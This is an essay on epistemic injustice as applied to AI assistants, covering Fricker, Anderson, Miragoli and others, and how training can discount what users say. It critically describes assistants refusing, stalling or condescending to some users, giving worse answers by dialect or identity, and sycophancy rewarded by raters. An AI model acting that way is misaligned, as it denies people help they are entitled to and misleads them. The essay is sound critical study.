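# Epistemic injustice and how AI assistants treat what users say

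## What epistemic injustice means and how an assistant weighs what users say

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person with knowledge to pass on or an experience to make sense of. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term in 1998, and her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing* gave the idea its standard form. She described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice about who a speaker is makes a hearer believe them less than they deserve. In hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation), people cannot understand or convey an important part of their lives because society shut their group out of shaping the concepts they would need.

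Philosophers have since applied the idea to courts, hospitals, psychiatry, the study of genocide denial and, more recently, software. AI assistants are language models that companies deploy to converse with people and act on their requests. Users tell them that a pain is new, that a landlord kept the deposit, or that a manager's jokes have a pattern. A reply's usefulness depends partly on how far the assistant accepts these reports and on whose words it uses to describe them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue that such systems can produce both of the injustices Fricker described. Her account was about human hearers, however, and it is disputed whether a machine can be prejudiced.

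### Testimonial injustice

A hearer who does not know a speaker has to guess quickly how far to trust their competence (are they in a position to know?) and their sincerity (are they telling the truth?). Hearers seldom have time to investigate, so they rely on stereotypes, which Fricker defines neutrally as widely held associations between a social group and one or more attributes. Many stereotypes are reliable and useful, such as the assumption that a family doctor knows about rashes.

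Fricker (2007) holds in her first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, that the credibility a hearer gives a speaker should match the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Giving less credibility than the evidence supports is a credibility deficit, and giving more is a credibility excess. Prejudice rarely makes anyone reject a plainly believable statement outright, but even a small deficit can push a statement below the point at which the hearer would have accepted it. Suppose the evidence warrants 80% confidence in what a speaker says, the hearer acts on anything above 70%, and prejudice takes off 15 points. The hearer is then only 65% confident, so she does nothing and misses a piece of knowledge. (The numbers are only an illustration. Fricker doubts that any precise science governs these judgments.) Her first example of a trigger for prejudice is accent, which hearers take as a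 sign of class or region and often, especially in a one-off exchange, as a sign of how much the speaker knows.

A hearer can give a speaker too little credibility without doing him an injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up an acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his views on a technical question in ethics. He is in fact an ethicist who works for a medical department. The philosopher has underrated him innocently. Even if her search was careless, Fricker would call it a stupid mistake rather than a testimonial injustice, because nothing ethically bad went into it.

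The deciding factor is identity prejudice, a judgment about people of a social type that resists contrary evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* illustrates this with a case Fricker took from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor abstract thinkers, and never meets contrary evidence. Then he goes to university and studies beside very capable women. If he still holds the belief there, he is prejudiced, not just badly informed. Fricker adds that in the cases that concern her most, some ethically bad feeling about the group sustains the belief. The prejudice need not be a conscious belief. A committed feminist may react with distrust to female political candidates because old images still influence her after she has given up the beliefs behind them.

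Fricker's fullest illustration is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Maycomb County, Alabama, in 1935, the prosecution accuses Tom Robinson, a young Black man, of raping Mayella Ewell, a poor white girl. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in his boyhood. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent and convicting him out of malice. When the prosecutor asks why he did so many unpaid chores for Mayella, Robinson answers that he felt sorry for her. The answer is true and to his credit, but it ruins him because people in that courtroom do not accept a Black man pitying a white woman.

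Her other main example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, is milder. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Unlike the jury in Robinson's case, he doubts her grasp of the facts rather than her honesty, and he probably means to be kind.

Fricker calls Robinson's case systematic because the prejudice against him affects him in work, law, politics and every other part of life, and being disbelieved is only one of the harms it causes. In her contrasting example of an incidental case, the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic dislike of one research method and underrate everyone who uses it. This may wreck a researcher's career, but it does not affect whether the researcher is believed elsewhere, such as by the police. Kay and colleagues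 give a real example from Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city switched its supply to a polluted river. The authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigations found alarming levels of lead.

Fricker thinks that dismissing speakers in this way wrongs them as well as wasting useful information. She explains this wrong using the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information. An informant tells you something, while a source of information is a state of affairs from which you can work something out. For example, if a guest arrives wet and shaking an umbrella, you can infer that it is raining without being told. A person can be either, and drawing conclusions from a guest's umbrella does no harm. The wrong occurs when someone is trying to tell you something and you treat them only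 as a source, like a felled tree whose age you read from its rings.

Several philosophers find this too narrow. Robinson's jurors believe he knows what happened in the Ewell house but think he is lying about it, and a mere source of information, such as a tree, cannot lie. José Medina adds that a hearer can accept someone's answers while giving them no say in what the questions are. These seem like fair objections to a general theory of the harm, but the distinction is still useful for assistants because someone who types a message is always both an informant and a source. Someone who writes in misspelled English that a chest pain gets worse lying down has told the assistant a medical fact and unintentionally given some evidence about their schooling or first language. If the assistant responds to the spelling at the expense of the symptom, it treats the user as a source rather than an informant.

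### Hermeneutical injustice

Carmita Wood worked in nuclear physics at Cornell University until repeated sexual harassment by a professor damaged her health and she left. When she applied for unemployment insurance, the form asked why she had left, and none of the options fitted. She could say only that it was for personal reasons, and she did not get the benefits. The phrase "sexual harassment" came out of a feminist consciousness-raising group at Cornell in the 1970s, after she had left.

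Fricker uses the story to show a harm that comes before anyone judges credibility. People make sense of their lives with hermeneutical resources, the shared words, concepts and stories of their society, and powerful groups have had more say in what those resources contain. Where a group has had little say, the resources can lack concepts for its experiences. Everyone may share this gap, but it doesn't harm everyone. In Fricker's telling, the professor may have lacked the concept too, and it did him no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats her comparison with a country whose free healthcare excludes dental care. The exclusion applies to all citizens but hurts only those who cannot pay a dentist.

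No particular person commits this injustice, and Fricker calls it purely structural, but it can combine with testimonial injustice. Before doctors recognised post-partum depression, a woman who had it struggled to describe what was wrong and so sounded confused, and her doctor and husband were already inclined to think women unreliable.

Wood's own story may not fit the theory. Berenstain, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, points out that Fricker relied on the writer Susan Brownmiller's retelling and quoted nothing from Wood. In transcripts of her hearing, Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who treated women as "second-class citizens and inferior beings". She had also complained to his superior before she left, without success. Berenstain concludes that Wood understood perfectly well what was happening and that people in power would not listen. This seems right about Wood, because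 her own words are better evidence of her state of mind than a later summary. Berenstain accepts that some people who experience harassment cannot make sense of it, so the category still has real cases. But the textbook example of a missing concept may be an example of hearers ignoring someone who had the concepts she needed.

### Later concepts and earlier work

Much of the work after Fricker concerns that possibility, and several of its terms are useful for describing assistants. The philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguished two ways of silencing a speaker. Testimonial quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", as The Feminist Wire quoted her in an interview. The audience doesn't register what the speaker says as testimony. In testimonial smothering, the speaker silences herself by leaving out whatever she expects the audience to be unable to take in. For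 example, an employee might report a colleague's rudeness but omit the sexism because she knows how the supervisor will look at her.

Dotson also named contributory injustice, in which a hearer keeps using prejudiced concepts even though the speaker's community has developed good ones for the experience and they are available. Gaile Pohlhaus's term willful hermeneutical ignorance largely overlaps with this but focuses on the hearers. Members of a dominant group could learn the concepts that marginalized people have worked out, but they dismiss them in advance and so continue to misunderstand the world. Berenstain reports Pohlhaus's suggestion that this may describe Wood's situation better than a gap in the language does. Under both ideas, people are responsible for refusing to use words that already exist, whereas a gap in the language is nobody's fault in particular.

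Elizabeth Anderson argued that institutions can produce unfair credibility deficits without anyone being at fault, through habits that are innocent taken singly. People favour their own group, and people who talk to each other often converge on a common picture of the world, which she calls the shared reality bias. But if a society sorts its members into separate schools, offices and neighbourhoods along lines of inequality, advantaged people converge on a picture of their own, and what disadvantaged people say starts to sound like nonsense to them. Anderson therefore proposes a structural remedy, integrating the groups.

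Fricker replied that a purely structural testimonial injustice could only be pre-emptive, meaning that nobody asks the person to speak. Once someone speaks, she argued, there is a hearer who receives their word with prejudice. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, reports an objection that seems to me hard to answer.

Segregation also shapes the evidence that hearers have. A juror or official who has heard only one side's view of the world may reason rationally from that evidence and still give a truthful speaker too little belief. This can happen without any prejudice, and even when the speaker does get to speak. Of the later concepts, this is the easiest to apply to software because it requires no ill will. If the engineers and raters behind an assistant came mostly from a few similar places, their judgments could converge in the way Anderson describes.

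Others had described these wrongs long before Fricker named them. McWilliams cites Sojourner Truth, who observed in 1867 that there was a great stir about Black men getting their rights and not a word about Black women, and Anna Julia Cooper, who in 1892 called the Black woman the "mute and voiceless note" of the American South. Patricia Hill Collins later explained how "controlling images" of Black women lead audiences to reject their testimony. In 1984, more than twenty years before Fricker, Hortense Spillers wrote about a "lexical gap" where an understanding of Black women's sexuality should be, which is close to Fricker's second kind of injustice.

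Berenstain charges Fricker with ignoring this work entirely and so failing to treat women of color as people who create knowledge. Black women in the United States had been analysing sexual coercion by employers for generations, and Berenstain argues that a reader who knew this would have been slower to assume that Wood was confused. Kay and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but still build on Fricker's framework because they find it expressive and because later work on algorithms relies on it. This is reasonable so long as the gap model does not become the only one in use.

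### How a user's words shape the reply

An assistant is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again until the reply is complete. No separate component judges credibility, so any credibility a user's statement gets shows up as a shift in the token probabilities. If the words "I am a nurse" make a precise answer about dosage more likely, the assistant has given that statement some credibility.

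The network's general tendencies come from training, which begins with pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Training lowers the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over the text, so the network is penalized for giving a low probability to what the writer wrote next. The formula doesn't distinguish fair responses from common ones. If people on forums tend to answer a certain kind of poster with suspicion, predicting that suspicion lowers the penalty. Kay and colleagues add that such data over-represent the groups who dominate online, so a model reproduces their voices more readily and has less material from everyone else. In Fricker's terms, pretraining can pass on both stereotypes and limited hermeneutical resources.

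A pretrained network only continues text. To make an assistant of it, developers usually train it on examples of good replies and then on human ratings. In a common version, a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two candidate replies, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

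Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies. Suppose a user describes her life with a term from her own community, and one reply keeps the term while another swaps in a more familiar word. If nine raters in ten prefer the swap, the formula puts its score about 2.2 points higher ($\ln 9$). The tenth rater may be the only one who knows the term, but that rating only narrows the gap, and training still favours the swap. Raters also usually can't check what users say about their own lives. Some will reward a reply that treats the user's account with caution, and others will reward agreement, which encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers now use AI models with written principles for part of the rating, so the outcome also depends on the principles and on which replies the models favour.

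Training sets a model's parameters, which are the same for all users. Differences between users come from the context, the text the model processes before it replies. This includes the user's message and usually a system prompt, which comes before the message and contains instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product. Users typically never see these instructions. The operator can write that users are verified clinicians, or that they are members of the public who should not get dosage figures, and the model will give the same sentence from the same person different weight in each case.

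Many assistants also have a memory feature that saves notes from past conversations and inserts those that look relevant into later ones. This can spare people from explaining themselves repeatedly. It can also put a psychiatric diagnosis someone mentioned in March into the assistant's context in June, when they ask whether their employer has underpaid them.

Finally, users reveal traits without stating them. In the training text, dialect, spelling, vocabulary and punctuation correlate with region, age, education and first language. A network that predicts text well has to learn these correlations because they help it predict what comes next, so nobody needs to program a category for "uneducated user". This closely parallels Fricker's remarks on accent. She thought accent mattered most in one-off exchanges, where the hearer has little else to go on, and a new conversation with an assistant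 that has no stored memory is such an exchange.

### What a discount looks like in a reply

Most outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's weights, so evidence of a discount generally has to come from what the assistant writes. Imagine a user who says that her pelvic pain is getting worse, that her doctor is gaslighting her, and that she wants to know which tests to ask for. A discount on her word could take any of these forms:

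- A worse answer. The reply is shorter, vaguer or less accurate than another person would get for the same question. She reads about rest and painkillers, while someone else learns about endometriosis and how to request a referral. She never sees the other reply, so she has no way of noticing.
- A refusal. The assistant declines to discuss tests and tells her to see a doctor, which she has done. Refusals work like the threshold in Fricker's account: a slight loss of credibility can flip the outcome from a full answer to none.
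- Condescension. The information may be correct, but the reply explains what she plainly knows already, or soothes her when she asked for a list. Greenleaf's remark to Marge belongs here.
- An unrequested correction. The assistant tidies her grammar, or tells her that doctors generally have good reasons for their decisions, when she had asked about neither.
- A translation into other terms. The reply accepts her facts and changes her framing, the concepts and emphasis with which she presented them. "Gaslighting" becomes "a communication difficulty", and the suggestion that the doctor did something wrong is gone.

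The last of these is the most obvious place to look for contributory injustice, because the assistant can believe the user's facts and still drop her concepts. Any of the five can also be the right response to a particular message, so a single transcript seldom shows whether the assistant believed the user less than it should have. Testimonial smothering does not show up in the replies at all. A user who has learned to expect a lecture on respecting doctors does not mention the gaslighting in her next message, so the conversation that follows looks fine.

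## Whether a machine can wrong a speaker by discounting their word

A user who gets a vague answer, or a grammar lesson she didn't ask for, can complain about the product. To call the same reply a testimonial injustice is to add that it wronged her as a knower. There is a short argument that no assistant can do that:

1. A hearer commits a testimonial injustice only by giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of identity prejudice.
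2. Identity prejudice is a culpable attitude. The hearer holds a view of a group against the evidence and is open to blame for holding it.
3. An assistant has no attitudes, and blaming it makes no sense.
4. So an assistant has no identity prejudice (from 2 and 3).
5. So an assistant cannot commit a testimonial injustice (from 1 and 4).

The first two premises closely follow Fricker's 2007 book. She needs the culpability condition in premise 2 to distinguish injustice from honest error, such as that of the philosopher who mistook an ethicist for a medic.

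Someone who accepts that a machine cannot wrong a speaker can still want the assistant fixed. They would see the bad reply as a defect, like a misprint in a bus timetable, which can make a person miss a funeral without wronging them as a knower. Whether discounting is a defect or an injustice matters in practice because companies trade defects off against each other. A developer could reasonably leave a mere defect alone so long as the average user gets good answers, but if discounting is an injustice, the user whose word the assistant discounts has a claim of her own even when the average user is well served.

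The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must find a false or unstated premise. Some philosophers drop the prejudiced hearer from premise 1. Others define prejudice in a way that does not require blame, and so reject premise 2. One can also accept all three premises about the assistant and say that the real hearer is the company behind it, a possibility the argument does not cover.

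### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) supports premise 3, although it is about what machines say, not how they take in what people say. Sparrow and Flenady start from a near-consensus among ethicists that machines cannot be moral agents. They accept it because they think we can hold someone responsible only if we can make sense of that person feeling remorse. They argue that we tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by faces, voices and bodies, and that nobody knows what remorse would look like in something resembling a filing cabinet. They admit that this reason is controversial and add that any other argument for the same conclusion will do.

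They add to this a theory of assertion from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On his view, asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to accepting that it conducts electricity, and may not also call it aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not grasped what the words mean. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. We can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we can from a light sensor, but the parrot has asserted nothing because it has taken on no commitments.

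Sparrow and Flenady argue that if nobody can hold a machine to account for a claim, the machine has not made one. Its output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human being vouches for it. But the person who vouches often can't check how the machine arrived at the output, a problem they call the testimony gap. Communities can work around the gap by settling who is qualified to vouch for which systems, but they can't close it, because any such settlement may later turn out to have been irresponsible.

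They grant in a footnote that ChatGPT can report that a red thing is not green, but object that it cannot stop at a red light. That contrast between words and deeds is weaker now that companies deploy assistants that carry out tasks as well as talk about them. The footnote also includes the claim that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible for failing to stop. The paper's argument depends on this claim, which new capabilities don't affect.

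The argument about speaking largely applies to hearing too. For Brandom, hearing is also something people do. Hearers keep a kind of score: they attribute commitments to a speaker, judge whether she is entitled to them, and can be challenged on that judgment. A person's standing depends on these judgments. Someone may think herself a good chess player, but whether she has that status depends on players whose authority she accepts. If an assistant cannot take on commitments, it cannot keep score, so it cannot refuse anyone the standing of a knower any more than a parrot can. This strengthens the objection, because the exchange then has no hearer at all.

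Even so, someone may still wrong the speaker. Imagine a benefits office that trains a parrot to squawk "liar" at certain accents, and a clerk who sends those claimants to the back of the queue. The parrot disbelieves no one, but the office has still treated truthful claimants as liars. So a wrong to a speaker requires someone answerable in the arrangement, but that person need not be the one who receives the speaker's words. Sparrow and Flenady reason in much the same way about predictive policing. They argue that if a police force uses a system's outputs to justify arrests in an over-policed minority community, expert testimony that the system is reliable is not enough. The justification also has to address the history of policing and the effects of the arrests.

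Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when this helps to answer a practical question, without attributing intentions to them. We can treat them as if they were human hearers in the same way. For example, we can say that an assistant "doubts" a user and mean only that her words changed its output less than they should have, which leaves open whether anyone is to blame.

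### Injustice without a guilty mind

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, gives the main grounds for rejecting premise 1. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, explains Anderson's position by contrasting transactional injustice, which one person does to another, with structural injustice, which appears at the level of institutions. Anderson names three sources of unfair credibility deficits: favouritism towards one's own group, the shared reality bias, and unequal access to the markers of credibility.

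Her example of a marker is grammar. Suppose a society gives some groups bad schools, and people from those groups grow up using non-standard grammar. A hearer wants to know whether a speaker can make a judgment that takes education, so he treats standard grammar as a sign of schooling, which it is in that society. He would drop the rule if it stopped working, and the speaker may well use it herself. Neither of them is prejudiced, but she loses credibility because of a school system that had already treated her unfairly. An AI assistant can easily be in the hearer's position, since it learns the same correlation from its training text and may give her a less detailed answer because of it.

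Fricker had described power of this sort herself. She wrote in 2007 that when a group stays out of the democratic process although nobody in particular excludes it, the power at work is so dispersed that we should think of it as "lacking a subject". She did not extend this to testimonial injustice at the time. In her keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, she describes the concept as having expanded since 2007 from an exclusively transactional one to include a structural form, and she credits Anderson. Anyone who rests premise 1 on Fricker's authority is therefore relying on a version of the idea that she has since widened.

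Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, applies the structural view to machine learning. Because these systems find patterns by statistical frequency, he describes them as behaving like conformists, who value what is common because it is common. For example, someone who searches for an interpretation of "Hey Jude" gets richer and more accurate results than someone who asks about a song by the Italian singer Paolo Conte. This conformism is neutral in itself, because it could sideline neo-Nazis as easily as climate scientists. It becomes unjust when groups with less power are underrepresented in the data, because the uncommon material that the system handles badly then tends to come from them. Miragoli cites research by Emily Bender and colleagues, who noted that 67% of American Reddit users were men in a 2016 survey and that women and girls made up only 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's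 contributors.

Miragoli's main example of a wronged speaker is Negasi, an imaginary Ethiopian asylum seeker in Germany whose true story an automated system rejects. The full automation is invented, but several countries have tried using machine learning to assess asylum claims, and Miragoli reports that algorithms at the British Home Office treated nationality as a risk factor. The case doesn't fit Dotson's testimonial quieting, because the system processed Negasi's application as an application, and it could hardly have worked otherwise. The system denied him the result his words entitled him to, which Miragoli calls testimonial spurning.

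He also describes zetetic (inquiry-related) injustice, a wrong to people who are trying to find something out. In his example, Laure, a botany student, has learned from Indigenous pickers that some ways of harvesting sweetgrass improve the crop. Her committee rejects her thesis proposal on the grounds that everyone knows harvesting damages crops. Later research proves the pickers right, but Miragoli thinks the committee would have wronged her even if they had been mistaken, because it blocked her inquiry without good reason. People often come to assistants as inquirers, so this may be the more useful of his two concepts.

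Miragoli treats prejudice as less a matter of anyone's beliefs than of flaws in the environment where people look for knowledge, so the wrong doesn't require a guilty mind. But Miragoli built the argument around search engines, recommendation systems and scoring systems, and it fits assistants imperfectly. Frequency drives pretraining, while later training on ratings and written principles can favour a rare answer over a common one. Current assistants can also explain many words that seldom appear in their training text. How far an assistant conforms has to be measured and can't be inferred from its design.

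Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, argue that software which recommends diagnoses or treatments can shut patients and staff out of the thinking that good care depends on. A patient knows about her daily life, her values, what she counts as good health and how she copes with her illness. This knowledge never reaches the decision if the software that stands between her, the clinic and medical research has no way to take it in. They conclude that designers should aim to include these perspectives from the start, and they question the idea that doctors will soon have a duty to use such tools as the state of the art. On this view, the wrong lies in how the people and the software are arranged, so looking for a prejudiced component would miss it.

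Fricker replies to Anderson that once someone has spoken, testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer. AI assistants are an awkward case for this claim. If premise 3 is true, there is no prejudice in the exchange when an assistant discounts what a user has said. Either the user has suffered an injustice without a prejudiced hearer, or she has suffered no injustice. The second option seems odd when the assistant discounts the words of the same social groups that a prejudiced clerk would.

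The weakness of the structural reply is that it leaves nobody in particular responsible for putting things right. Christman has a related worry. He agrees with Anderson that some deficits need collective remedies, but he argues that such remedies fail, and may lack legitimacy, if the people living under them don't share the values behind them. His example is affirmative action in the United States, which many white people resent. Retraining an assistant can run into the same problem. The developer doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, but does have to persuade the people who write the principles and rate the replies. If raters regard a new rule about believing users as pandering, their ratings will undermine it.

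### Prejudice as a disposition

Premise 2 claims both that prejudice is an attitude and that people deserve blame for it. The claim about blame is doubtful even when applied to humans. Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, reports that many philosophers writing on implicit bias think people are not blameworthy for it, because it operates outside their awareness and control. If they are right and premise 2 is also right, then a recruiter who disbelieves a candidate out of implicit racial bias does him no testimonial injustice, which is hard to accept. Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, allows for a middle position, in which someone can be responsible for a prejudice, and ought to regret it, without being at fault.

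With blame gone, what remains of prejudice is a judgment about a group that resists contrary evidence. A model could have a disposition of that kind whether or not it has beliefs. The test is what happens to a gap between speakers as evidence comes in. Write the hearer's odds that a statement is true as

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

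where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Take a hearer who begins with 50% confidence in speakers from one group and 30% in speakers from another, a gap of 20 points. Each speaker then produces two independent documents of strength 9. After the first document the hearer is at 90% and 79%, and after the second at 99% and 97%. The gap has almost closed. Whatever was wrong with the starting point, this hearer responds to evidence.

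Now suppose the hearer also discounts the documents because of who supplied them, and treats each one from the less trusted group as having strength 2. Speakers in that group end up at 63% while the others reach 99%, which widens the gap to about 36 percentage points. These figures are only illustrative. An observer can detect the pattern from the hearer's outputs alone, whether the hearer is a person or a model.

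Applying this to an assistant takes some care, because evidence can reach a model through training or within a conversation. A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so nothing a user says about her group changes its general tendencies. This holds for every topic, so it is little evidence of prejudice. Solomon, the prejudiced student, had the chance to learn better at university, but a deployed model gets a comparable chance only when its developer retrains it. The conversation offers a better test, because the model does respond to what it reads there. If a user attaches payslips and emails, and her account still counts for less than another person's with the same documents, the model has the disposition.

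A model that discounts what a person says because of who she is differs from a stuck thermometer, although an objector could say that both are merely malfunctions that resist evidence. The thermometer gives everyone the same wrong reading and doesn't assess what anyone says. A harder objection is that a model may have nothing like the contempt or other bad feeling behind Fricker's central cases. This difference affects how we should regard the hearer more than what happens to the speaker, who is disbelieved on the same grounds and with the same resistance to evidence in both cases.

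### The people behind the model

The hearer may be the company that deploys the assistant, rather than the software. The company has chosen to receive what people tell it through a machine, much as it might hire receptionists and give them a script. If the company's script requires them to ask every complainant whether she is quite sure, it is the company that wrongs the complainants. On this view, Premise 3 can be true and the conclusion still irrelevant.

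In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that public institutions as well as individuals need the virtue of testimonial justice. This implies that an institution itself, and not just its members, can fail to listen fairly. If police, juries and complaints panels lack this virtue, she argues, some groups cannot contest wrongful treatment and so are not politically free. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, likewise argue that epistemic justice in medical AI depends on who holds power over its development and use.

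One good reason to hesitate before saying that the company wrongs the user is that no employee has heard her or formed a view of her. Löhr makes a similar point about speech in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy for its owner, who answers for what it says. Löhr replies that assertions and promises create obligations between particular parties. When a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film, the user complains to the chatbot, and it apologises. He concludes that we must either deny that chatbots speak or extend the idea of responsibility to cover them, and he prefers the second. However, a company can wrong someone through a policy without having formed a view of her. A landlord who tells his agents to ignore complaints from one estate wrongs tenants he has never heard of.

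The other reason is fairness to the developers. They often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, and Miragoli warns that looking for biased engineers hides the causes in the data and the design. Sparrow and Flenady add that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they could not vouch for. In the literature on implicit bias, Holroyd describes how people who are not to blame for having a bias may still be to blame if they learn that they probably have one and do nothing to limit its effects. The same standard suits companies. An operator who writes into the system prompt that users exaggerate is responsible. So is a developer who tested for unequal treatment, found it and released the model anyway. A developer who never tested has a weaker excuse each time someone else publishes such a result. The structural account is still needed for a discount that nobody could have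 foreseen, which is the only case where no one is responsible.

### Too much belief in the machine

All of these replies depend on finding something that gave the speaker too little credibility. Kay and colleagues make a separate argument, based on people's excessive trust in the machine. They write that testimonial injustice in the algorithmic setting "requires a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm". Because humans are the ones who trust the algorithm too much, the objection about machine minds doesn't apply.

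Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, develop the idea through a parole case, which Kay and colleagues summarise. A prisoner wrongly lost his chance of parole because of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend. He gave the human supervisors evidence for his case but stayed in prison. Because the program was opaque, he could not show where it had gone wrong, and his word counted for little against a score nobody could explain. Symons and Alvarado do not think every such loss of standing is unjust, but they hold that it matters morally even when the person suffers no other harm. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* reports Alvarado's claim that an algorithm that outperforms people can still do this kind of harm.

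Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, makes a similar argument about scores that estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A patient describes her pain, but her score is high, so the doctor trusts the score by default and withholds the drug. Pozzi holds that the score's authority devalues the patient's testimony whether or not the score is accurate in her case. Pozzi is right to object to this default, because a doctor who stops listening as soon as the score appears shuts the patient out of the consultation even if the score is correct. But a doctor who hears her out and then gives more weight to a well-tested score has done nothing obviously wrong.

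The historian Coreen McGuire calls the general pattern mechanical epistemic injustice, a term from her 2020 book *Measuring Difference, Numbering Normal*. *Mechanical Epistemic Injustice* (McGuire 2026) applies the term to the Post Office scandal in Britain. Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office accused the people running the branches of taking the money. The paper describes a courtroom scene from a television drama about the scandal, in which Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster, correctly insists that the system produces the shortfalls "out of nowhere". An expert says there is no evidence of a fault, and nobody believes Castleton.

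McGuire shows that the Post Office had done something similar between the world wars. It tested its telephones against a device called the artificial ear, which set the standard for normal hearing too high. Subscribers who could not hear well on the telephone but managed elsewhere blamed the system. The Post Office told them that the problem was their hearing and charged them extra for a "telephone for the deaf". Miners had the same problem with the spirometer, which estimates lung capacity and adjusts the result for disputed factors such as race, sex and class. They knew that dust was making them ill, but officials used the readings to justify refusing some of them compensation. McGuire wants to return responsibility to people, which in the Horizon case means Fujitsu and particular individuals at the Post Office, who could otherwise have blamed the computer.

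Believing a machine too much may be a testimonial injustice if excess credibility can wrong people. Fricker did not think it wrongs anyone in the way a deficit does. Dyck, in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, disagrees, using a model in which members of a community choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs and learn from each other's results. When members of a dominant group trust one another too much, the group can gain an advantage in knowledge over everyone else. *Adjust Both* adds that when a court compares two sources, correcting its view of only one may not be enough. Suppose a sub-postmaster deserves 7 out of 10 for credibility and the software deserves 5, but the court gives him 5 and the software 9. If the court corrects only its view of him, he rises to 7 and still loses to the software's 9. A court could overrate the software this way without any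 prejudice against sub-postmasters.

For the same reason, Castleton's case is not a testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense. McGuire's account mentions no prejudice against a social group, only misplaced faith in a computer. It seems better to say that the Horizon victims suffered a different kind of serious epistemic wrong than to stretch the concept of identity prejudice to cover branch managers. Kay and colleagues' word "requires" is also too strong for assistants, because a user who gets a worse answer has lost something even if she thinks it is worthless and nobody else reads it.

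Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people check and debate what AI systems say about history or law but dismiss anything a system says about its own inner states. They do so because of the kind of speaker it is, before considering the particular statement, which resembles testimonial injustice. Petruzella does not claim that this wrongs the system, since that would depend on whether systems have interests, and asks only that people evaluate its statements by the same procedures as other testimony. The obvious reply is that people can check a claim about the Battle of Hastings, whereas a model learned to talk about feelings from humans describing theirs. Petruzella grants that this reply has force but thinks it doesn't justify refusing to consider the statements. The argument draws on Sanford Goldberg, who holds that a hearer commits testimonial injustice by failing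 in an obligation to the speaker, whether or not harm follows. When the hearer is an assistant, Goldberg's view supports the objection that a machine cannot wrong a speaker, because it is difficult to see how something that is accountable to nobody could have obligations.

### One report of discrimination under each account

Grace, a care worker born in Nigeria, tells an assistant that her manager gives nearly all the night shifts to her and the two other African staff. She says three months of rotas show this and asks how to make a formal complaint. The assistant replies that rotas depend on many things, suggests she may have misread the situation, and recommends a friendly chat with the manager. It does not mention the grievance procedure. Suppose her account is true. Suppose also that when a white British colleague reports the same pattern in the same words, the assistant explains the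 procedure and the time limits.

| Account | Verdict on Grace's case | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fricker's 2007 definition, read strictly | A defect, but no testimonial injustice | A prejudiced person writing or approving the reply |
| Sparrow and Flenady | The assistant has neither asserted nor disbelieved anything | A person or company vouching for the reply |
| Anderson | Unjust if the difference comes from wider social inequality | A random fault unrelated to any inequality |
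| Miragoli | Unjust: the reply spurns her report and blocks her inquiry | A reply that gives her the procedure she asked for |
| Herzog and Branford, extended from medicine | Unjust: her knowledge of the workplace plays no part in the advice | An assistant that asks about the rotas and uses the answer |
| Prejudice as a disposition | Unjust if the gap stays when both users attach the rotas | A gap that closes once the rotas are there |
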